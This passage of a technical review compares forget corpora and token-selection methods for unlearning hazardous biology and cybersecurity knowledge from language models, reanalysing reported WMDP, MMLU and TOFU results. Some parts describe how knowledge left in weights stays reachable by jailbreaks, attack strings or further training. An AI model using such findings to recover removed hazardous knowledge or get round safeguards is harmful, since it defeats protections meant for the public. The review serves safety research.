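The model's score of 47.2% on the cybersecurity questions is well above chance, so it has some knowledge to forget. If it guesses at random whenever it lacks the answer, it has the answer to about 30% of the questions. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so some of this knowledge may never appear in text that the model writes. A user who already knows part of the subject could still get it by asking a specific question.

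A corpus written by the model can also miss rare knowledge that the model is able to express. Suppose a fact turns up in one of every 10,000 passages that a model writes about biosecurity. A corpus the size of BiForget's biology corpus, 9,196 passages, has a 40% chance of not containing it. Raising the temperature makes rare facts more likely to appear, but it also makes the model invent more.

Asking follow-up questions works better. Kim and colleagues' method prompts the target model for facts about a person, uses GPT-4o to split the output into single facts, and then prompts the target model for details of each. In a test on TOFU with gradient ascent, the probability of the correct answers fell from 0.990 to 0.372 with the follow-ups and to 0.409 without them. It fell to 0.303 with the original facts as the forget corpus, so the generated corpus was still incomplete.

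By Kim and colleagues' count, material the model had never learned made up 54% of their corpus, even after they dropped inconsistent answers, and 68% of a corpus made with Jin and colleagues' method. A model asked about an obscure subject will often make something up, and the invention then enters the forget corpus as if the model had learned it. Having the target model write the text therefore doesn't remove the mismatch that Kim and colleagues found so damaging.

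When a model writes its own forget corpus, its refusals leave out the most dangerous material. A model trained to decline questions about weapons will write freely about vaccines and laboratory safety, but evasively or not at all about the most hazardous subjects. That knowledge stays in the weights, where a jailbreak can reach it. Tests on famous people and fictional characters don't reveal this problem because those subjects don't trigger refusals.

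An outside generator such as GPT-4o-mini, which has had its own safety training, may also refuse. A developer who trained the target model could instead generate the corpus with a version saved before refusal training. Anthropic similarly used a version of Claude without that training to write test documents for its filter. The earlier version should have nearly the same knowledge as the finished model and refuse less often, but the corpus would need the same protection as any other hazardous text.

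## How much of a document should count as hazardous?

Every method described so far chooses documents or passages for the forget corpus and then treats all of their text as hazardous. But a virology paper that belongs in the corpus also contains an introduction to the immune system, a description of the statistics, and thousands of words such as "the" and "of". RMU's forget loss averages over all the tokens in a passage, so each token of a funding statement counts as much as each token of a dangerous method.

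Unlearning on a whole virology paper can also alter the model's activations for ordinary words such as "the". The damage isn't equal everywhere "the" appears, because its activation also reflects the words before it. ELM avoids part of the problem because an expert and a novice are about equally likely to write "the", so its loss has little effect on such words. With most other methods, a developer who wants higher precision has to select smaller units, such as sentences, question-and-answer pairs or single tokens.

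### One harmless paragraph as an example

Suppose again that a model should forget how to bake sourdough, and that the forget corpus includes a paper with this paragraph:

> Bread has been a staple food for thousands of years. We fed the starter every twelve hours and baked each loaf at 250 degrees. If the dough stayed flat, we left it somewhere warmer. We bought the flour from a local mill. Error bars show the spread over three trials.

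About ten of its 50 words convey the baking knowledge: "fed", "starter", "twelve", "hours", "baked", "250" and "degrees" in the second sentence, and "dough", "flat" and "warmer" in the third. Counting words is a crude measure of knowledge, but it shows what each choice gains and loses.

| Unit | Text that enters the corpus | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | All 50 words | 20% | 100% |
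| Sentence from the paper | "We fed the starter every twelve hours and baked each loaf at 250 degrees." | 50% | 70% |
| Sentence written from a test question | "Sourdough bakes at 250 degrees." | 60% | 30% |
| Tokens marked by a classifier | starter, twelve, hours, baked, loaf, 250, degrees, dough | 88% | 70% |

All three finer selections lose the advice about flat dough. The classifier marks "dough" but misses "flat" and "warmer", because these ordinary words rarely have anything to do with baking. Journal articles already contain little troubleshooting advice, and a finer selection may discard much of it.

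### Sentences written from test questions

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) used a language model to write sentences that state only the fact behind each WMDP question. It started from a version of the benchmark without duplicates or questions that test a skill, and kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, because many long answers consist mostly of harmless words. That left 189 questions in biology and 298 in cybersecurity, about 15% of the benchmark in each field.

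For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 simple paraphrases of the tested fact, with instructions to add nothing unnecessary. Sondej and colleagues used only three of the 20, or 567 sentences in total for biology. They found that using more made unlearning worse, and suggest this was probably because the first sentences were better than the later ones.

They compare these sentences with an earlier set of paraphrases by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. In the example they print, the older paraphrases are at least 40 words long and the new ones about 15. Many of the extra words are about the need for careful oversight of virus research, so unlearning the older text would also tend to make a model worse at discussing oversight. If 15 words is typical, the whole biology corpus has about 8,500 words, which is shorter than two papers from the official corpus.

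Sondej and colleagues say that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the disruption to the model's other abilities, but they give no figure. Their main experiment doesn't measure this reduction, because every unlearning method in it used the same short sentences.

That experiment does suggest that short sentences alone aren't enough. *RepSelect* stopped each method once it had changed Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, RMU barely lowered the per-token probability of the correct biology answers, from 0.160 to 0.159. *RepSelect*'s own method lowered it to 0.017.

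The difference comes from where each method changes the model. Sondej and colleagues found the directions in which the model's activations vary most on the forget sentences. In one layer, the 50 strongest directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on ordinary biology text. When converted into vocabulary, the strong directions correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and to common words such as "the". Their method weakens the update along the strongest directions, while RMU and the other methods make much of their change there. Even a forget sentence with no padding therefore consists largely of material that also appears in harmless text.

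They illustrate the same problem with a harmless fact. They computed the update that would make a small model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, counting only the loss on the answer. It overlapped 84% with the update for a fact about another capital, but only about 50% with the update for the same fact in German or Spanish. Applying it would therefore tend to damage a neighboring fact more than it removed the same fact in another language. A developer can face this problem even when the text marked as hazardous is a single word.

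### Questions and answers extracted from passages

The question-and-answer pairs that Gemini Flash wrote for *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* are another kind of smaller unit. The paper suggests that unlearning on the raw official corpora had worked poorly because the forget and retain texts differ in many ways unrelated to hazard. These differences probably include format and style. An unlearning method can reach a low loss by making the model behave differently on the two kinds of text, without much effect on its answers to WMDP questions. Once both kinds of text consist of short questions and answers, they differ mostly in subject matter.

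The rewriting should also raise precision, since a model told to write questions about a paper is unlikely to write one about its funding statement. But a good exam question isn't necessarily about anything dangerous. The question in the one published pair from the cybersecurity forget text is how address space layout randomization makes an attack harder. This is a standard defense that shuffles where the parts of a program sit in memory, and introductory security courses teach it. The pair contains no padding, yet a developer would probably want the model to keep most of what is in it.

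The researchers tried several combinations of data before choosing this one. They don't report how much the question-and-answer form improved on the raw text, and their explanation, though plausible, is untested.

These pairs prepare the model for the test less directly than *RepSelect*'s sentences do, because Gemini worked from passages rather than WMDP questions. They can include facts that WMDP doesn't cover. But their format is close to an exam's, so a model could get worse at answering questions about virology and still be able to explain the same material in an essay. The question-and-answer pairs in the retain text help protect the model's general ability to answer questions, but they don't rule out this narrower failure.

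### Labeling tokens before training

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) applied token selection to pretraining data, whereas *Deep Ignorance* had removed whole documents. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the neighboring knowledge to keep.

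One argument for filtering tokens rather than whole documents comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its developers trained it on English documents, but it still learned some French from short quotations inside them. A document filter would have had to delete a lot of English to remove those quotations.

They labeled a sample of text in three steps:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. It had about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Language models wrote a description of each feature and picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a quality check.
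2. They labeled a token as medical if at least two medical features were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above the mean).
3. They extended the label to neighboring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This step is meant to mark the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running a model of that size over all the pretraining data would cost too much, so they trained a classifier of 224 million parameters on 8.2 million labeled tokens. It processes text in both directions because the words before and after "virus" determine whether it is a medical or a computing term. Its F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that *Deep Ignorance* used.

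Rathi and Radford then filtered medical tokens in two ways. *Masking* keeps the tokens in the new model's context but never trains the model to predict them. *Removal* replaces them with a placeholder.

In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering while preserving more biology. The two methods differed much more at 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. Restoring the lost ability by further training took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

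The figure of 7,000 probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers used the same labeling procedure to strip non-medical tokens from the test text, so what remained was roughly what the filter was built to remove. On two medical exams, models scored near chance after either token or document filtering, so the exams could show little difference between the two. Token filtering had a clearer advantage on open-ended health questions, where it made correct answers much rarer than document filtering did.

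Their most useful result for building a forget corpus is that a token classifier trained on rough labels, which cost less to produce, was only slightly worse than one trained on detailed labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, and gave each token the label of the text around it. This makes sense because "the" is common in both medical and non-medical documents, while "catheter" is common only in medical ones. A developer could use the official biology corpora in the same way, labeling every token in a forget paper as hazardous at first, but the classifier would then also mark the ordinary medicine in those papers as hazardous.

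### Weighting tokens during unlearning

A developer who already has a forget corpus can leave the documents whole and change how much each token counts. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) separates words tied to the unlearning target from general words and applies the forget loss only to the first group. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) finds the relevant tokens by comparing predictions from two assistant models trained on different data.

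Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, need no second model. They use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the target model is about the next token. If p_i(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at position i, then the entropy H_i and the weight ω_i in a text of n tokens are

$$H_i=-\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}$$

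After "the capital of", for example, many names are possible, so the next token gets a high weight. After "in spite", the model gives "of" a probability close to 1, so that token gets a weight near zero. The weights always average 1, so they redistribute the forget loss without making it stronger overall.

Koh and colleagues tested the weights on WMDP, using gradient ascent on a small open model, StableLM Zephyr 3B. They chose settings that gave every version roughly the same MMLU score, so the versions differ mainly in how much hazardous knowledge they remove.

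| Tokens in the forget loss | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.0% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| All, weighted equally | 39.8% | 29.8% | 35.1% |
| All, weighted by entropy | 36.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% |
| Named entities only | 36.5% | 28.6% | 35.1% |
| Nouns only | 38.6% | 31.3% | 34.3% |

Entropy weighting lowered the biology score by a further 3.4 points and made no difference in cybersecurity. Selecting the names of people, places and other entities with standard language software did as well in biology and slightly better in cybersecurity. All four versions also removed about half of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU, so none would be acceptable in practice.

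Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, got better results from a different signal. They hide the nouns in a passage and measure how much this changes the probability of each token. They score each token by combining that change with entropy, which gets 30% of the weight, and apply the forget loss only to the top-scoring fifth of tokens. The comparison below uses RMU on Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

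| Tokens in the forget loss | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.9% | 54.3% | 66.3% |
| All | 42.4% | 30.2% | 57.5% |
| Top fifth | 42.0% | 26.2% | 62.3% |

In biology, the model forgot about as much as before but kept nearly five more points of general ability. Higher precision should have this effect, since the excluded four fifths of tokens were apparently causing damage without contributing to forgetting. But selecting too few tokens can leave the removal incomplete, as happened in a test on TOFU's invented authors that selected only a tenth of them. Wu and Zhou also didn't test whether further training brings the knowledge back, and they acknowledge that traces may survive in the tokens they skip.

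Finding the right tokens may matter less than the loss applied to them. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) compared several weightings on TOFU, where other researchers had marked the words that carry each answer. Their score is the percentage of knowledge lost on the forget questions minus the percentage lost on the retain questions.

| Tokens | Loss | Net score |
|---|---|---|
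| Weighted by entropy | Gradient ascent | 39.4 |
| Correct tokens, marked in advance | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| All tokens | Fading | 41.5 |
| Correct tokens, marked in advance | Fading | 86.2 |

The fading loss multiplies each token's update by a power of the token's current probability, so training stops suppressing a token once it has become unlikely. Plain gradient ascent with perfect token labels did slightly worse than the fading loss applied to every token. Adding perfect labels to the fading loss more than doubled its score. Yüce and colleagues also trained a scorer to find the tokens without labels, and it reached 78.1 with a modified fading loss. A developer should therefore fix the loss before spending much effort on labeling tokens.

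### Informative tokens and unlisted facts

The TOFU results may not apply to hazardous knowledge. In TOFU, every answer is something the model should forget, so the informative words and the target words are the same. In a virology paper, the name of a licensed vaccine is as informative as the name of a dangerous technique, and neither entropy nor a list of nouns distinguishes the two. Yüce and colleagues' scorer favors tokens that the model can lose without getting worse at the retain text. If that text is WikiText, which covers little vaccine research, the scorer could easily mark vaccine terms for removal.

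Entropy can also give real hazards the wrong weight. It is high for facts that the model never learned, and Kim and colleagues found that putting such facts in a forget corpus damages other knowledge. Dangerous facts that the model learned well have low entropy, so they may get little weight. Partly because of this second problem, Wu and Zhou give more weight to the effect of hiding nouns.

Token weighting does cover more, because every document stays in the corpus and contributes its most important words. Sentences written from a list of questions cover only the facts on the list. *RepSelect*'s list also leaves out skills and long answers, where procedures and troubleshooting are most likely to appear. Kim and colleagues' results with invented authors suggest that a model that unlearns 189 facts will keep most of its other knowledge.

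The benchmark would not reveal this, because *RepSelect*'s forget sentences paraphrase all 189 biology questions, including the 95 used to measure forgetting. Sondej and colleagues held those 95 back only from the simulated attacker who tries to restore the knowledge. The benchmark is still fair for comparing unlearning methods, since every method had the same advantage. But a low score after training on paraphrases of the questions is weak evidence that a model has forgotten hazardous biology in general. A more informative test would be to unlearn the sentences from one half of the questions and measure the score on the other half.

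## Which corpora make models forget most at the least cost?

Zhu and colleagues ran several hazard corpora through the same unlearning methods in the paper that introduced the textbook pipeline, and Xu and colleagues did the same in the paper that introduced BiForget. Both teams tested the official WMDP corpora, the textbooks, the lists of keyword facts and the filtered text. Although each team was also testing a corpus of its own, the official corpora came first or close to first in most runs. The order of the other corpora is much less certain, because the two papers report very different scores for some of the same combinations of corpus, model and method.

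### Unlearning utility

A developer can make any model forget by wrecking it, so a fair comparison has to include the cost. Zhu and colleagues combine forgetting and cost in one number, unlearning utility:

$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

S_f is the percentage change in the model's score on the hazard questions. S_r is the average percentage change on three general tests: grade-school arithmetic, trivia questions and MMLU. If unlearning changes none of these scores, U is zero.

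Take Mistral-7B after RMU with the official biology corpus. Its biology score fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, so

$$S_f = \frac{30.9-67.5}{67.5} \approx -54.2\%$$

Zhu and colleagues give S_r as −5.2%, which makes U = 27.1 − 2.6 = 24.5.

The −5.2% doesn't follow from the scores printed beside it. Arithmetic fell from 50.2% to 48.6%, trivia from 56.8% to 55.8% and MMLU from 59.6% to 56.9%, an average change of −3.2%, which would make U 25.5. One gets the published figure only by dividing the MMLU score by 63.8%, Llama-3's original score. The matching rows for Llama-3 have the reverse problem, so the two models' MMLU scores are probably in each other's rows. This affects the comparison of corpora only for RMU in biology, and any correction leaves the four corpora in the same order for both models.

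S_f understates forgetting because guessing scores 25%. Mistral's S_f was −54%, but it lost 86% of its margin over guessing. Utilities also can't be compared meaningfully across subjects. If Mistral fell exactly to chance without losing any other skill, its utility would be about 31 in biology but only about 20 in cybersecurity, where it started closer to 25%. A score below 25% raises utility further, although a model that does worse than chance hasn't forgotten more. Because S_r is an average, a model can lose nearly all of one skill and still have a positive utility.

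### Twelve settings on Mistral and Llama-3

Zhu and colleagues tested two models with three methods in two hazardous subjects. The table gives the utility they report for each corpus.

| Model and method | Biology: official | Textbook | Keyword | Filter | Cybersecurity: official | Textbook | Keyword | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 13.7 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 10.5 |
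| Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 17.6 |
| Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 4.1 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 2.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 22.4 | 17.8 | 8.7 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.3 | 14.1 | 7.4 |

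In biology, the official corpus performs best in five of the six settings. Part of its lead comes from including papers that the experts used to write the test questions. The textbooks come within about two points of it with RMU on Mistral and trail by five to 13 points in the other four settings where it leads.

The keyword facts are unreliable. With RMU, they did not lower Llama-3's biology score, which was 71.0% before and 71.2% after. With RR, however, facts from the same list cut Mistral's score from 67.5% to 37.5%. The filtered text also cut Mistral's score to 37.5% with RR, but it did far more damage to general performance, which the biology questions don't measure. Mistral's MMLU score fell to 28.6%, barely above guessing, whereas with the keyword facts it stayed at 58.6%.

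Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that the textbooks "consistently" beat the alternatives. The textbooks beat both the keyword facts and the filtered text in eight of the 12 settings, and one of those two beat the textbooks in the other four. That is a good record, even if the filtered text was a weak alternative.

### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the official corpus loses its lead mainly because of one setting. With RR on Mistral, both corpora brought the cybersecurity score down to about chance, but the official corpus cut the arithmetic score from 50.2% to 3.7%, while the textbooks left it at 47.7%. Without that setting, the official corpus has a mean utility of 17.6 and the textbooks 16.8.

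The official text can't be the whole cause of the collapse, since the same text and method lowered Llama-3's arithmetic score only from 75.3% to 73.7%. The length of the passages may have contributed. Zhu and colleagues capped each RR sample at 256 tokens, which is only about 3% of a typical official cybersecurity passage (about 8,000 tokens). A textbook passage of a few sentences probably fits whole. But passage length was the same for both models, so it doesn't explain why only Mistral lost its arithmetic.

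Preliminary runs by Zhu and colleagues give some further evidence that textbooks work better than the official corpus for making Mistral forget cybersecurity. They tried Max Entropy, which pushes the model's predictions towards uniform uncertainty, but dropped it because the models no longer wrote fluently. It lowered Mistral's cybersecurity score from 41.5% to 27.6% with the textbooks and to 33.8% with the official corpus, with a similar loss of general ability. In biology the official corpus again worked better, leaving a score of 38.8% compared with 48.8% for the textbooks.

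The results may differ between subjects partly because the official cybersecurity corpus matches the test less closely. *SHRED* searched the official corpora for the longer words in each correct WMDP answer, and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of these matches were coincidences, which are more likely in the biology corpus because it has more than ten times as much text, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, the official cybersecurity corpus clearly lacks the advantage that the biology corpus gets from being tied to its own test.

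The keyword facts have the highest cybersecurity utility with RMU on Mistral, but this means little. About two thirds of their 2.5-point lead over the official corpus comes from scoring 23.0% when the official corpus scores 24.4%, and both scores are below chance.

In several other settings, very different texts gave nearly the same result. With RR on Llama-3, for example, the official passages and the textbooks were only 0.3 points apart. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) may help explain this. It finds that RMU and negative preference optimization still work when the forget text is paraphrased, partly masked or cut short, and suggests that a few essential cues to meaning matter more than exact wording. This tolerance has limits, since RMU failed with the keyword facts on Llama-3.

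### Damage to neighboring subjects

Utility gives little weight to the harmless subjects closest to the hazard, which unlearning is most likely to damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticizes WMDP's use of MMLU because only a small fraction of MMLU's questions are near the forgotten topics. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology from three newer models and found that ten biology and health subjects, with 15% of MMLU's questions, accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in the overall score.

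If unlearning lowers a model's score by 20 points in each of those ten subjects and nowhere else, its MMLU score falls by three points. If the model started at 60%, its utility falls by less than one point, even though it can no longer help a medical student.

Zhu and colleagues do report two neighboring subjects separately. The scores below are for RR.

| Model and corpus | Hazardous biology | College biology | College medicine |
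|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 67.5% | 72.9% | 57.8% |
| Mistral, official | 28.0% | 69.7% | 56.8% |
| Mistral, textbook | 31.8% | 56.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3, before | 71.0% | 74.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3, official | 29.2% | 57.6% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3, textbook | 37.7% | 73.4% | 59.9% |

On Mistral, the official corpus is better than the textbooks on every measure. On Llama-3, it removes more hazardous knowledge but lowers the college medicine score by 20 points, compared with three for the textbooks. A developer who cares about medical uses might well prefer the textbooks, even though they leave the model's utility score five points lower than the official corpus does. The developer could not have predicted from the makeup of the two corpora which model each would suit.

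### The BiForget comparison

Xu and colleagues tested the same four kinds of corpus, plus their own, on Llama-3-8B. They used RMU, ELM and their earlier method OBLIVIATE, which combines masking with distillation (training a model to match another model's outputs). They report only one MMLU score and one arithmetic score for each corpus, so any loss of general ability can't be divided between biology and cybersecurity. The last column shows the utility formula applied to their figures, where S_f is the average change in the two hazard scores and S_r is the average change in the two general scores.

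| Method and corpus | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Arithmetic | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1% | 47.2% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0 |
| RMU, official | 28.4% | 26.3% | 59.1% | 72.6% | 24.1 |
| RMU, textbook | 33.0% | 27.2% | 45.0% | 71.5% | 16.1 |
| RMU, keyword | 70.4% | 38.2% | 62.1% | 71.6% | 3.8 |
| RMU, filter | 55.8% | 46.9% | 49.4% | 72.2% | −0.4 |
| RMU, BiForget | 26.5% | 28.6% | 62.7% | 72.6% | 24.9 |
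| ELM, official | 32.2% | 27.1% | 61.6% | 70.1% | 22.4 |
| ELM, textbook | 60.2% | 45.3% | 60.1% | 70.2% | 2.4 |
| ELM, keyword | 65.5% | 46.3% | 59.3% | 70.3% | −0.3 |
| ELM, filter | 68.8% | 46.3% | 60.6% | 71.9% | −0.4 |
| ELM, BiForget | 29.3% | 33.9% | 57.3% | 70.2% | 18.2 |
| OBLIVIATE, official | 32.1% | 25.7% | 61.7% | 64.9% | 21.4 |
| OBLIVIATE, textbook | 59.2% | 28.0% | 57.5% | 71.3% | 11.3 |
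| OBLIVIATE, keyword | 62.5% | 30.6% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 10.0 |
| OBLIVIATE, filter | 61.6% | 31.6% | 60.6% | 72.0% | 10.0 |
| OBLIVIATE, BiForget | 24.4% | 26.5% | 61.0% | 70.1% | 25.3 |

BiForget and the official corpora are practically tied, with mean utilities of 22.8 and 22.6. With all three unlearning methods, BiForget removed more biology knowledge than the official corpus but less cybersecurity knowledge. Of the five corpora, it lowered MMLU scores the most under ELM and the least under RMU.

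The textbooks do much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' paper, with a mean of 9.9. Under RMU, they removed nearly as much hazardous knowledge as the official corpora, but MMLU fell by almost 19 points. Under ELM, both hazard scores changed little.

Xu and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models by automatically searching for strings of text that make a model produce the answers it was trained to forget. Under attack, the models that had unlearned BiForget's text gave fewer correct answers than the others. The test is useful because knowledge may still be recoverable from a model that scores low on plain questions.

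The BiForget paper also presents BiForget as more efficient because its biology corpus has 9,196 chunks of 128 tokens, while the official one has 24,453 entries. Those entries are whole papers, so the official corpus is far larger than its count suggests, but RMU uses only a few hundred samples from either corpus.

On the Harry Potter novels, the two teams reach opposite conclusions about textbooks. Zhu and colleagues found that textbooks worked better than excerpts from the novels in all six settings, but some rows of their table contain errors. For RMU on Mistral, they reported a utility of 13.6 for the excerpts, but the other scores in that row imply about 30, close to the textbooks' 31.6. Xu and colleagues used a different model and different methods. In the three runs where the model kept appreciable ability on the text it was meant to retain, unlearning with textbooks preserved less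 of that ability than unlearning with excerpts.

### Opposite results for the same text

The teams' disagreement about Harry Potter could be due to different models and methods. They also disagree about biology, where that can't be the reason because both used RMU and ELM on Llama-3-8B with what should be the same four corpora. These are the biology scores after unlearning.

| Biology corpus | RMU, Zhu and colleagues | RMU, Xu and colleagues | ELM, Zhu and colleagues | ELM, Xu and colleagues |
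|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 27.8% | 28.4% | 56.7% | 32.2% |
| Textbook | 49.2% | 33.0% | 45.0% | 60.2% |
| Keyword | 71.2% | 70.4% | 51.3% | 65.5% |
| Filter | 56.7% | 55.8% | 39.6% | 68.8% |

With RMU, the teams' scores differ by no more than a point on every corpus except the textbooks, but with ELM they differ by 14 points or more on all four. Zhu and colleagues found that the filtered text made the model forget most and the official text least, while Xu and colleagues found the reverse. The choice of test questions can't explain the ELM differences, because with 1,273 questions the sampling error on each score is only about 1.4 points.

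The way Zhu and colleagues chose their settings is a likely source of trouble because it favors corpora with erratic results. For each corpus, they tried nine combinations of settings for ELM and 18 for RMU, ranked the results by a utility that included the WMDP score itself, and averaged the best three. If one corpus gave a utility of 10 at every setting and another gave anything from 0 to 20, both would average 10, but the best three of nine results from the erratic corpus would average about 16.

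The procedure also weakens the case for automation. The textbook pipeline needs only the name of a domain, but the settings for its published results were chosen using a test that experts had written for that domain. A developer facing a new hazard has no such test and would have to guess the settings or reuse those from another subject.

Choosing by test score doesn't explain the official corpus's poor results with ELM, though. Xu and colleagues found a setting that cut the biology score to 32.2% with little damage elsewhere, which gives a utility of about 25 in biology alone. If Zhu and colleagues' search had produced a run like that, their rule would have picked it over the runs they reported, which have a utility of 7.4. Yet both teams list the same ranges for the main ELM settings.

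The two teams may have trained for different lengths of time. Zhu and colleagues ran ELM for 800 steps, and Xu and colleagues give no number. But longer training should increase forgetting for every corpus, so it alone wouldn't explain why the official text did better in one paper and the other three did better in the other. Xu and colleagues also don't describe how they chose their final settings from the ranges. If they used the same settings for every corpus, those settings may have suited the official text and left the others undertrained.

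A difference in code or a mistake seems at least as likely. In several of Zhu and colleagues' ELM rows for Llama-3 in biology, the reported loss of general ability doesn't match the individual scores. For the textbooks, they report a loss of 6.1%, but the scores imply 16.1%. With the recalculated loss, the filtered text ranks above the textbooks, and the official text remains last. Their claim that textbooks can beat official biology text is based only on this setting, so it deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

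Random variation between runs could account for some of the smaller differences. Zhu and colleagues drew forget passages with four random seeds, and Xu and colleagues averaged over five runs, but neither team reports the spread of its WMDP scores. Kim and colleagues do report the spread in their comparison of corpora about invented authors, which used three seeds per corpus. After gradient ascent on one corpus, models scored 0.847 out of 1 on the facts to be kept, with a standard deviation of 0.005. After gradient ascent on another, they scored 0.380, with a standard deviation of 0.195. If results for hazard corpora vary nearly as much as they did for that second corpus, a gap of a few points of utility is very weak evidence that one corpus is better than another.

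### Newer models and other kinds of knowledge

Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are small models from 2024, and current models contain much more knowledge. Before unlearning, Qwen3.5-35B, one of the models Jin and colleagues tested, scored 83.2% in biology and 57.6% in cybersecurity, 10 to 12 points more than Llama-3. Old models remain common in this research. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests its method on Llama-3-8B and the older Yi-34B.

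No published study appears to directly compare hazard corpora on newer models. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) comes closest, comparing two forget corpora of ordinary facts on Qwen3.5-27B. One was a "superficial" set covering the facts to be forgotten, and the other also included supporting facts that could lead the model back to them. Both had 236 examples. With all five methods tested, the corpus with supporting facts caused more forgetting but also more damage to nearby knowledge. With plain gradient ascent, the forgetting score rose from 0.871 to 0.926 and the score for nearby knowledge fell from 0.857 to 0.745.

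Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a much older model, Llama-2-7B. The original training facts made the model forget more than their generated corpus did, but also did more damage to other knowledge. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.989 to 0.331 with the original facts, and to 0.621 with the generated ones. A corpus that covers a subject in more depth tends to make the model forget more related knowledge too, so the corpus that causes the most forgetting may often not be the one that does the least damage.

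The trade-off isn't universal. *From Anchors to Supervision*, which also used Llama-2-7B, compared its stepwise questions about famous people with questions that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia pages. After gradient ascent, the score on the person was 0.537 with the stepwise questions and 0.596 with the Wikipedia ones. The score on related people and facts was 0.638 with both.

The available evidence on hazardous knowledge in newer models compares unlearning methods while holding the corpus fixed. Jin and colleagues ran nine methods with the official biology corpus. Gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only from 83.2% to 81.0%, but it lowered Gemma 4's from 78.9% to 28.6%. RMU lowered Qwen3.5's to 44.1% without reducing its MMLU score. So the official corpus still works on newer models, but how well depends heavily on the method and the model.

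Much of that forgetting was also temporary. Jin and colleagues then put the models through ordinary further training on 250 million tokens of instructions, with the life-science material removed. This raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 44.1% to 78.3% after RMU, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% after their own method, which moves the hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the network and then deletes those parts. The final scores were 35 points apart even though both methods used the same forget corpus. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report scores after this kind of training, so their rankings apply only to models that nobody trains further.

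## How much hazardous content do generated corpora contain?

Textbook corpora lower WMDP scores, sometimes almost to chance, but that doesn't show that any of their text would help an attacker. Checking this requires reading the text, and Zhu and colleagues print the openings of six passages, two from each of their textbook corpora.

| Textbook corpus | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
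| Biosecurity | Participatory governance with local communities and indigenous peoples | How different cultures look after their health, with tea in Asia as an example |
| Cybersecurity | How a security team learns from an incident, with computer logs compared to diaries | How organizations share information about threats |
| Harry Potter | Healing spells and potions as modern and traditional medicine | The history of prejudice between wizards and Muggles |

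None of the four security passages would help an attacker. At most they are basic knowledge, which the WMDP scheme keeps. The two cybersecurity passages are about defense, and Li and colleagues built WMDP mostly from offensive knowledge so that unlearning would do less harm to defenders. Both passages would have failed Mixtral's filter for the official cybersecurity corpus, since neither gives instructions for an attack. The passage about tea has no visible connection to biosecurity.

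Six openings of 256 characters each are weak evidence about corpora of 20,000 passages, and Zhu and colleagues don't state how they picked them. If they drew the two biosecurity passages at random, both would be harmless about 5% of the time even if 78% of that corpus were hazardous, so the two passages are strong evidence only against a corpus that is almost entirely hazardous. If they picked the passages by hand, they may have chosen typical ones, which would be better evidence than two random ones. But careful researchers would also avoid printing a dangerous passage, which would make the corpus look less hazardous than it is. Their paper gives no count of hazardous passages, but they released the dataset, so a specialist could settle the question by reading a random sample.

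### Where the mild text comes from

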